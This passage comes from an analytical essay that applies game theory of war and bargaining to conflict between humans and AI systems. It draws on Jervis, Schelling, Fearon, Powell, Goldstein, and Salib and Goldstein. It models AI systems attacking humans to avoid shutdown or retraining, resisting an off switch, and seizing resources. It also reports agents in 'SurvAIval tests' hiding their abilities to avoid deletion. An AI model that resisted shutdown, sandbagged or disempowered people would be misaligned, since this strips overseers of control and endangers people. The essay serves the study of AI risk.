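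*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when the problem is severe and when it is mild. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states often have no equivalent way to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that it could help the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. He was right, but Germany's colonies and trade were still vulnerable to the British navy.

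The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't realise they look dangerous. A government that thinks everyone knows it is peaceful will treat any objection to its weapons as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis gives the example of US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that any country which felt threatened by the new NATO alliance should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

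### A game between two frightened sides

Fear can turn an arms race into a war only if striking first offers some protection. Suppose two sides each decide whether to strike or wait, without seeing the other's choice. One side's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −100 |
| **Strike** | 5 | −50 |

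Neither side wants anything the other has, and both like peace best. Let p be the chance that the other side strikes. Then

value of waiting = 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

value of striking = 5(1 − p) − 50p = 5 − 55p.

Striking is better once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so a side that is 90% sure of its neighbour's good intentions should attack. Such an attack would be pre-emptive, meaning it is made because the other side's attack seems imminent.

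The threshold depends on how much a side loses from each mistake. If it strikes a neighbour who would have waited, it gets 5 instead of 10, a loss of 5. If it waits and the neighbour strikes, it loses 50. If a is the loss from wrongly striking and b the loss from wrongly waiting, the threshold is a / (a + b), here 5/55. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this rule, stated as odds, in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

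Concern for others raises the threshold, but by less than one might hope. If a side counts the other's gains and losses at a tenth of its own (w = 0.1 in the earlier rule), the threshold rises from 9% to 26%. Only a side that counts them at more than nine-tenths of its own would never strike out of fear. A hostile agent with w = −0.05 strikes even when it is certain that the other side will wait.

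### Schelling's burglar

The game doesn't explain where the 9% might come from. Each side's decision depends on what it thinks the other side fears, and the other side's fear depends on what it thinks the first side fears. Schelling studied this loop in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of the book.

Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks he is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether a temptation to shoot first, too weak to matter by itself, could grow through these layers of suspicion until two rational people fired.

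In Schelling's first model, suspicion of the other side's suspicion can't cause a war by itself. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or accident, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. Suppose that in the game above they are 5% and 8%. Both are under the 9% threshold, so neither side has a reason to strike, and each can see that the other has no reason either. If the 8% rises to 10%, the 5% side does better by striking. The 10% side can work this out, so it strikes too. War goes from unlikely to certain, even though one side's figure is still only 5%.

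This result depends on both sides knowing how likely the other is to attack by mistake, and on both calculating calmly, so it doesn't show that mutual suspicion is harmless in general. Schelling found that the spiral does appear if people become more likely to shoot as they become more nervous. Suppose each person's chance of shooting is 2% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 4%. If each is instead 2% plus nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20%, ten times the initial 2%. Governments can behave similarly even when nobody is nervous, for example by setting their warning systems to react to weaker evidence when they feel threatened.

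### How a few aggressors can unravel peace

Schelling's other assumption, that each side knows how dangerous the other is, rarely holds between rivals. In *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström survey models in which each side knows only its own reluctance to fight. In these models, a very small chance of meeting a real aggressor can lead everyone to attack.

In the game above, striking a peaceful neighbour lost everyone 5. Suppose instead that each side suffers a private loss, perhaps moral or political, whenever it strikes, so that its total loss from striking a peaceful neighbour can be anything from −1 to 29, with every value equally likely. The 3% of possible opponents with a total loss below zero are aggressors, who strike whatever they expect the other side to do. Everyone else would prefer peace, and strikes only if the chance of being attacked is more than their total loss divided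 by 55.

The aggressors alone frighten the least reluctant of the others, those with a loss below about 1.8, into striking. Together, these two groups make up 9% of possible opponents. That frightens those with a loss below about 5.2 into striking too, which raises the share who strike to 21%. The share then rises to 41%, 79% and finally 100%. Even the most reluctant side strikes, because the chance of an attack is now above the 53% it would need.

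Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. They quote Hobbes's remark that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, people have to suspect everyone because they can't tell them apart. Their result assumes that there are no "doves", who would refuse to strike under any circumstances. Doves can stop the process before everyone strikes. If half of all possible opponents in the example were doves, only 20% would strike. The process also requires each side to reason several steps into the other's reasoning, and real leaders may not go that far.

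Fear can also make an agent back down. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) contrasts this trap with games like chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the worst result is that neither swerves. If the payoff when both sides strike were −110 instead of −50 in the game above, a side that expected an attack would do better to wait. So fear leads to an attack only where striking reduces the damage the other side can do.

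### Jervis's four worlds

With so many reasons to attack, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are harder to destroy than people, so they can usually risk waiting to see what happens. The rest depends mainly on two variables.

One factor is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect your own. In peacetime, the balance affects arms races. If defence has the advantage, a state can answer its neighbour's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own. If one side adds 100 guns and each response is half the size of the last addition, the two sides together will never add more than 200. If each response has to be bigger than the last, the race has no natural end. In a crisis, the balance depends on whether each side's existing forces would do better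 by attacking or by waiting.

The balance between attack and defence depends mainly on geography and technology, but states can also deliberately shift it towards defence. Russia chose a broader railway gauge than its neighbours used, which made invasion harder in both directions. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Under these terms, each would have found it hard to attack the other across the ocean.

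The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. In one of Jervis's examples, two rivals keep their nuclear missiles on submarines. Each can use the missiles to retaliate against the other's cities, but would need different weapons to find and sink the other's submarines, so it can show restraint by not buying those weapons.

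The two variables produce four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | There is a security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe. Most of history looks like this. |
| **They look different** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression can succeed, so they have to watch for warning signs. | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves and probably fail. |

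Jervis put a nuclear standoff in his most dangerous category when each side's weapons are aimed at the other's and are easy to destroy on the ground. Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter more than the actual balance. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how exposed their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

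That makes the theory harder to test. Jervis couldn't say whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in the conventional warfare of the 1970s, even after studying a recent war. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, cites a finding by the political scientist James Fearon that the frequency of war over long historical periods doesn't match what the theory would predict. The theory still helps explain why some crises are more dangerous than others, but it can't reliably predict when wars will happen.

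### Does survival require dominance?

Jervis argues that states that only want to survive can sometimes be safe together. John Mearsheimer is much more pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, which Glaser calls the fullest statement of "offensive realism", he argues that great powers can never be certain of each other's intentions, that all of them can do each other some harm, and that none can call on a higher authority for help. The safest position is therefore to be much stronger than everybody else. So great powers look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense, even if they only want to survive, and they have little reason to stop before they dominate.

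Charles Glaser accepts most of the starting points but rejects the conclusion. Glaser (2012) calls it "a grave mistake" to look only at power, because an ocean or the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons can make a state hard to attack, and therefore safe, even if it isn't the strongest. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* also distinguishes states that want security from "greedy" ones that would expand even if they were safe. A state that arms heavily may convince a security-seeking rival that it is greedy, which makes the rival more afraid and more dangerous, so even a selfish state can have reason to show restraint. Glaser adds that uncertain states shouldn't simply assume the worst, since this can lead them to adopt overly provocative policies.

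In the game, they disagree about whether the strength a side gains by building up its forces outweighs the other side's reaction. Suppose a side that waits faces a 5% chance of attack, so its position is worth 4.5. By building up its forces, it would lose 80 instead of 100 if the enemy struck first. If the chance of attack stays at 5%, its position is then worth 5.5. If the build-up frightens the other side and the chance rises to 15%, its best option is worth only −3.25. The benefit disappears once the chance reaches about 6%, so even a small reaction cancels it. Mearsheimer's conclusion requires the gain in strength to outweigh the reaction, and there is no reason to expect this in every case.

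A state that only wants security will still sometimes expand. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) describes "deep" security dilemmas that reassurance cannot solve. If each side feels safe only with the larger army, they can't both feel safe, however peaceful they are. A minister to Catherine the Great held that "that which stops growing begins to rot", and a government that believes this will expand however its neighbours behave. Glaser also accepts that a state seeking only security may have good reason to expand when it faces a greedy rival.

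In *Security Studies*, Mearsheimer objected to Glaser's book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) partly because its theory is normative, meaning that it tells states what they should do instead of explaining what they do. This is a serious objection if the aim is to predict war. But to settle whether wanting to survive makes an agent seek dominance, Glaser needs to show only that a rational agent could do otherwise, and he makes a good case for that.

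His case is weaker for an agent that could win before anyone had time to react. It would gain dominance without the arms race, so the other side's fear would give it little reason to hold back. Soares expects a superintelligence to be in roughly this position, which great powers have rarely been in.

### July 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a war caused by fear. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with Germany's backing, declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on France. When German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August, Britain joined the war.

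Much of the evidence fits the first-strike game. Germany's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s had persuaded most European leaders that the attacker had the advantage. According to Jervis, each side believed that whichever army moved first could push far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other believed this too. Germany had enemies to its east and west and planned to defeat one quickly before turning to the other, so it felt it had little time. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought the powers rushed their decisions in July and August mainly because each feared that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow.

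Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal defences made it very hard to destroy a fleet in its harbour. When the war began, the British and German navies prepared to defend themselves instead of rushing to attack. As the theory predicts, the same governments in the same crisis behaved differently at sea, where they saw no advantage in striking first.

Fear of an imminent attack can't explain how the First World War began. Serbia was not about to invade Austria-Hungary, so the first declaration of war wasn't pre-emptive. France held its troops about ten kilometres back from the German border, partly to show Britain that it was not the aggressor, which is hard to explain if French leaders believed that striking first would decide the war. Jervis admits that his theory can't easily explain why the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war, although they already held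 much the same beliefs about attacking. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial power, and if he was right, fear was at most part of its motive. Some German leaders also feared how strong Russia would be in a few years, which is different from fearing an imminent attack.

Jervis thinks the question of whether Germany wanted to expand or to protect itself is partly misleading, because its leaders thought a successful attack would do both. In a later article, he makes a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have wanted missiles in Cuba partly to pressure the Western position in Berlin, which looks aggressive. But he cared about Berlin partly because he wanted to keep East Germany from collapsing and West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The same decision can look offensive or defensive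 depending on how far back you trace its purpose.

Fear of a first strike probably explains the speed of the last few days before war in 1914 much better than it explains the decisions that created the crisis. The fear was also partly mistaken. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage, and Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The war killed millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe. The same fear could lead to one only if the two sides had far more destructive weapons.

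### Making it safe to wait

Several things can stop frightened agents from attacking. In the game, they change how much a side loses by making a mistake or lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. The table shows the effect of changing the payoffs.

| Change to the game | Cost of wrongly striking | Cost of wrongly waiting | Strikes if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 9% |
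| Forces survive, so being struck first is worth −55 instead of −100 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| The victim can retaliate, so striking first is worth −90 instead of 5 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Both of these | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Peace is worth 60 instead of 10 | 55 | 50 | 52% |

Second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and then retaliate, has the largest effect because it makes an attack less useful and waiting less dangerous. A state may therefore benefit from making its enemy harder to attack. Schelling compares two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles.

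Inspection affects p instead. Suppose a state thinks there is a 12% chance that its neighbour is preparing an attack, which is enough to make it strike. Inspectors would notice such preparations 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.12 × 0.2) / (0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88) ≈ 2.7%,

which is well below the threshold. This helps only if the inspectors would notice in time and the state believes them. It also tells the state nothing about what its neighbour will want in ten years. Jervis suggests splitting large agreements into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Some important facts are also hard to inspect. Schelling points out that an outsider can count radars but can't see how much evidence a government will demand before it reacts to them.

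Reassuring words are easy to say, so aggressors can use them too. During the missile crisis, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that the Soviet leaders were "of sound mind" and knew they couldn't successfully attack the United States, which implied that Kennedy had no reason to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which friendly messages help if aggressors are rare and some of the peaceful types are very reluctant to fight. They also quote an ancient Greek commander who, according to Xenophon, tried to reassure the Persians by telling them that people had often done terrible harm by striking first out of fear. In Xenophon's account, the Persians then invited the Greek generals to another meeting and killed them.

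A signal that puts its sender at a disadvantage is more convincing because an aggressor would not want to send it. In another model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, based on work by Andrew Kydd, each side first decides whether to mobilise, and only a side that has mobilised can attack. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the original game and everyone is expected to mobilise and then strike, which gives each side −50. A side that visibly stays unmobilised gets 10 if its opponent only wants to be safe and −100 if its opponent is an aggressor. Staying unmobilised is therefore better if the chance of facing an aggressor is below about 55%, whereas in the original game a 9% chance of attack was enough to make waiting a mistake. Restraint works better here because the opponent sees it before deciding what to do, and an opponent that only wants to be safe then has nothing to fear.

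But if the opponent is an aggressor, the side that held back suffers the worst result in the game. Jervis thinks something like this happened to Britain in the 1930s. British leaders believed the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, so they were quick to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure. Their policy would have suited a Germany that only wanted to be safe.

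## Attack to avoid being overtaken: shifting power and broken promises

A state can attack a neighbour it is sure is peaceful today, because in ten years the neighbour may be much stronger and want something different. Such an attack is preventive, whereas the pre-emptive attacks in the previous section came from fear of an imminent strike. Some German leaders had this preventive motive in 1914, because Russia was modernising its army and railways.

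The attacker doesn't have to be hostile. It may only want to keep what it has, including its own existence, and the neighbour may have no plans to take any of it.

### Why there should always be a deal

Fear of a stronger neighbour doesn't fully explain a war, because the two sides could still make a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that war destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to agree on roughly what the war would have decided without fighting it. A rising state has a particularly good reason to offer concessions, since it wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak. A theory of war has to explain why the two sides don't reach such an agreement.

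In Fearon's example, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

More generally, let A and B divide a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

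p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a deal is possible whenever fighting causes any loss. The result assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling. The losses are measured relative to the stakes, so an agent fighting for its existence may regard its other losses as small, which narrows the range.

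Existence is also hard to divide, since an AI system can't be half shut down in any useful sense. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle, though he thought states could usually get around the problem with payments or by taking turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further, arguing that if one side would win the prize in a war with probability 0.7, the two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and destroy nothing. But the loser of the lottery might fight anyway, and an agent that puts its survival first would be especially unlikely to accept its own destruction after losing.

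That leaves two explanations. One is that the sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each expects to get $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare their evidence, but each has secrets and a reason to exaggerate its strength. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side can't be trusted to keep it once circumstances change.

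Powell thinks disagreement can't explain every war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know a lot about each other's strength, yet many such wars continue. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If ignorance had been the whole problem, a better-informed Britain would have given him enough to keep the peace.

### A promise A would break

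Suppose A and B divide one prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing stronger, and B would win a war tomorrow with probability only 0.2. Fighting costs B 0.1 and A 0.05. Whoever wins a war today takes both prizes, so war today is worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B, and 0.3 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.55 to A.

Fighting would give A and B a total of 1.85, while peace leaves the full 2 to share. A could give B all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's. B would then get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting.

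But tomorrow A could get 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 by going to war, so it would not settle for 0.6. If A can dictate terms by then, it will offer B only what B could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Even if A gives up everything today, peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to B. B attacks because it can get 1.3 by attacking today. B attacks even if it will be the one dictating terms tomorrow, because A would fight rather than let B have more than 0.25, and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 is still less than 1.3.

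A may be sincere when it promises B the 0.4, but A will be able to get more tomorrow, and nobody can make it keep its word. Neither side gains from the other's suffering, and A would give up a great deal to prevent the war.

If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could count on at least 0.4 tomorrow, and peace would be worth up to 1.4. The speed of the decline matters too. The next table adds a third day with another prize worth 1, and B gets the best terms A would accept.

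| B's chance of winning on days 1, 2 and 3 | Value to B of war on day 1 | Most that B can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 0.7, 0.45, 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.05 |

B ends up equally weak in all three rows, but in the last row it declines slowly enough that A can prevent an attack by making concessions as B weakens.

Powell's general condition covers any series of prizes. Let T be the value of all present and future prizes, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each side could secure by fighting at time t. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts. If A is the rising side, bargaining fails when

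δM_A(t + 1) − M_A(t) > T − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is how much A's power grows in one period, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. In the two-day example, A's power grows by 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2, which is more than the 2 − 1.85 = 0.15 they would save by not fighting, so there is a war.

The condition becomes simpler if both sides are very patient and A's chance of winning rises once, by Δ, and then stays constant. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, B attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth, B attacks when the rise is more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no rise in A's chance of winning is large enough to make B attack.

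Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that give their holder power, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Whoever holds the high ground can demand more afterwards, so conceding it leads to further concessions. He also describes a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If guarding against a neighbour takes 2% of a state's income every year, and a war that ended the threat would cost 30% of one year's income, war is cheaper for a state that looks more than 15 years ahead and is sure of winning. Soares makes a similar point about a superintelligence having to monitor people.

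### Past shifts in power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein collects historical cases of states attacking rivals whose power was growing. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. In several other cases, the shift in power was sudden. For example, Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway.

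Power has also shifted many times without such a war. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power without either country attacking the other. It was also the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. Both cases are compatible with Powell's condition if the losses from war would have been large enough, but nobody can measure those losses and the shift in power precisely enough to check. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory is more useful for identifying what raises the risk of war than for predicting wars.

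None of these wars was an existential catastrophe. A preventive war could become one even without weapons that could kill everyone, if the victor permanently disempowered humanity.

### A war between humans and AI

Goldstein applies the theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker systems because people can control them, and much stronger ones, which he compares to people who step on anthills. As one side becomes overwhelmingly strong, it loses less by going to war, so it has little reason to bargain.

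Suppose an AI would defeat humanity with probability 0.999, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.0001 of everything at stake. It would reject any deal that gave it less than 0.9989 of the total. Some deals would still be better for both sides than fighting, but they would leave people with at most about 0.1%, and the AI would gain almost nothing by accepting one.

Goldstein expects the usual causes of war to be especially strong when humans and AI are roughly equal in power. The first cause is disagreement about who would win. There has never been a war between humans and AI. Biological weapons might be useless against machines, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently, and people who can only imagine AI as an obedient tool may assume they would certainly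 win.

Suppose humans think they have a 70% chance of winning a war, the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, and war would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake. Humans will then demand at least 0.6 of the total and the AI at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, more than there is to divide, so the two sides can't agree. In general, no deal is possible when the two sides' combined overconfidence, here 0.3, is greater than the combined cost of war, here 0.2.

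In Fearon's account, states tend to exaggerate their strength to get a better deal. An AI that fears a preventive attack has the opposite incentive, to look weaker than it is until the danger has passed. Agents in the SurvAIval tests sometimes hid their abilities to avoid deletion. If capable systems do this, people could offer them too little and be surprised when they refuse.

Goldstein's second cause is the rapid growth of AI's power. AI systems have improved steadily with more data and computing power, some of their abilities have appeared suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Like B in the two-day example, humans would then have a reason to shut the AI down before it becomes too strong. The AI could work this out and attack first.

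This argument is strongest as evidence of which way power is shifting. Goldstein says that test results don't show who would win a war. For the same reason, improving results don't show how quickly the balance of power is shifting, and Powell's condition depends on that speed. The argument therefore supports a warning that such a war is possible, but not an estimate of its probability.

Two of the most important things people and an AI might bargain over would themselves shift power between them. If an AI accepts a working off switch, it gives up much of its ability to make people keep their promises in return. If people let an AI improve itself, they weaken their ability to enforce limits on it later. Even a compromise that allows only a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

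The third cause concerns how far a war would go once it started. Opponents sometimes limit a war, for example by sparing civilians, not using gas or nuclear weapons, or fighting only in certain places. Schelling argued that they can do this without negotiating if there is an obvious line that each expects the other to respect. Goldstein represents the choice with the following payoffs, listing Side 1's first.

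| | Side 2 fights a total war | Side 2 limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Side 1 limits the war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war, but each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The obvious limits usually apply to both sides in a similar way, so a side that bombs cities risks having its own bombed. But AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside ours. People would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for AI systems sparing human civilians. Of Goldstein's three causes, this one bears most directly on existential risk, because it could turn an ordinary conflict into an unlimited one.

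Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and creating similarities between the two sides, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A cap addresses the commitment problem directly if people can verify it. In the two-day example, B would accept peace on A's terms if A's growth stopped while B still had at least a 40% chance of winning. A territory might give both sides a recognisable border, but it would also give AI systems a protected place to grow stronger.

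### The prisoner's dilemma between AI and its owners

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) examines how the law affects this conflict. It also focuses on moderately powerful AI systems, which have a chance of escaping human control but would risk losing a fight.

Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. A company has a strong reason to do so if a replacement would serve its goals better. The company gets the benefit, while anyone who might help it could suffer the AI's retaliation. The AI in turn has a reason to disable the company and everyone who might help the company. Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs, with the AI's first.

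| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

"Attack" here includes humans shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and anything the AI does to stop people from pursuing their goals. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

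Each side also has a reason to disable the other permanently. An AI that killed one executive to avoid shutdown would still face everyone else, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily would have to expect its return. A dispute over shutting down one system could therefore grow into an existential threat.

In the earlier game between two frightened sides, both liked peace best. Here, each side gains by attacking even if it is certain the other is peaceful, because it takes over the loser's resources. Self-preservation explains why the AI prefers a payoff of 1,000 to 0, but it prefers 5,000 to 3,000 only if it also has a use for the extra resources. An AI that wanted only to be safe might be in the earlier, less dangerous game.

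Concern for people also changes the result. If the AI values each point for humans at w points of its own, it leaves peaceful humans alone when 3,000 + 3,000w is more than 5,000, or when w is above two-thirds. That is a great deal of concern, though the threshold depends entirely on the numbers in the table. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

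### Why some rights fail and others might work

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted gives it something to lose. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this right, people can still make the AI work for them, but they have to treat it somewhat better.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
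| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploiting the AI leaves humans better off if it doesn't attack and no worse off if it does. An exploited AI does better by obeying than by attacking, so there is no war. Humans are safe only while they exploit the AI, because it would attack if they became kinder and left it alone.

This peace is also fragile. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make the AI obey, people would have to give it more than 1,000 of that and keep less than 3,000, so they would prefer to leave it alone. The AI would then attack. The promise is hard to believe too, because each improvement in the AI's treatment makes its owners worse off. The AI therefore has reason to expect them to take the right away, especially if they fear it is becoming too strong.

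Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which would allow both sides to gain. Their argument starts with an ordinary sale. A buyer could gain by taking the goods and refusing to pay, or a seller by taking the money and delivering nothing, but a court removes that gain by enforcing the contract.

| | Both keep the deal | One cheats | Neither performs |
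|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 3 each | Cheat 5, victim 0 | 1 each |
| **Enforceable contract** | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |

A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no courts or victim left to enforce it. But the two sides could make a very large number of small deals, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. The AI needs to own property to keep what it earns, and it needs to be able to sue so that people can't simply threaten to damage it.

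One trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack happens once, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. The larger game then has these payoffs, again with the AI's first.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

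If one side trades, the other now does best by trading too. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that commerce encourages peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace talks. An older review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and none of this evidence involves partners whose abilities are as unequal as those of humans and AI might become.

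### How much trade is enough?

Mutual attack remains stable even with these rights, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but think both sides would choose trade because its payoff is much higher. The size of that payoff strongly affects how likely an attack must seem before a side attacks first. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, either will attack if it sees more than about a 0.1% chance that the other will. The threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 90% if it is worth 14,000.

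Their model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, so it loses everything it earned from earlier trades. But a real attacker would probably keep much of that wealth. If so, its past trades give it no reason to hold back, and it will compare the 5,000 with what it expects to earn in future.

Future trade may not be worth enough to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.06% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only about 3 / 0.0006 = 5,000. A 0.06% chance after each trade that there will never be another has the same effect. With one trade a day, that is roughly a 20% chance per year that trade will end. Larger gains from each trade would make peace more robust,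 but both sides must expect those gains to last.

### Would human work keep its value?

Whether trade lasts depends largely on whether people have anything to sell. They could sell land and materials at first, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would stop once the AI owned the resources it wanted. After that, trade would continue only if human labour remained valuable.

They expect AI eventually to be better than people at every useful task, but this need not end trade between them. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would lose her $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use more computing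 time to find primes.

This works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something people don't need. An AI that is short of computer chips can save chips by hiring people, but if it is short of energy, every person it keeps alive uses energy it could have used more efficiently itself. Salib and Goldstein say that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

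They reply that a powerful AI could develop fusion power and be short of chips again. That could happen, but an AI that kept making more chips could also run short of energy again. Soares's argument about industrial growth gives some support to this second possibility.

More basically, Alice's example shows only that trading with Betty is better than not trading with her, not that it is better than taking her house. If people's work is worth 5 a year to an AI, and the land and energy they use would be worth 8 a year to it, the AI gains by removing them unless its losses from an attack would offset the difference.

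Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep human work valuable. The law could stop AI systems from getting better at certain jobs that people still do best, and AI systems might invest in people's skills, as American companies invest in workers abroad. The legal limit would make both sides give up useful work, and investing in people's skills makes sense only if training a person is a better investment than building another machine.

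### Would rights make AI too strong?

One objection to giving AIs rights is that an AI with property could buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that for most systems, rights would not affect the danger. A weak AI would remain controllable, and an extremely strong one could defeat people with or without rights. A moderately powerful AI would attack if it had no rights, so in their model granting rights can't make war more likely and at worst delays it.

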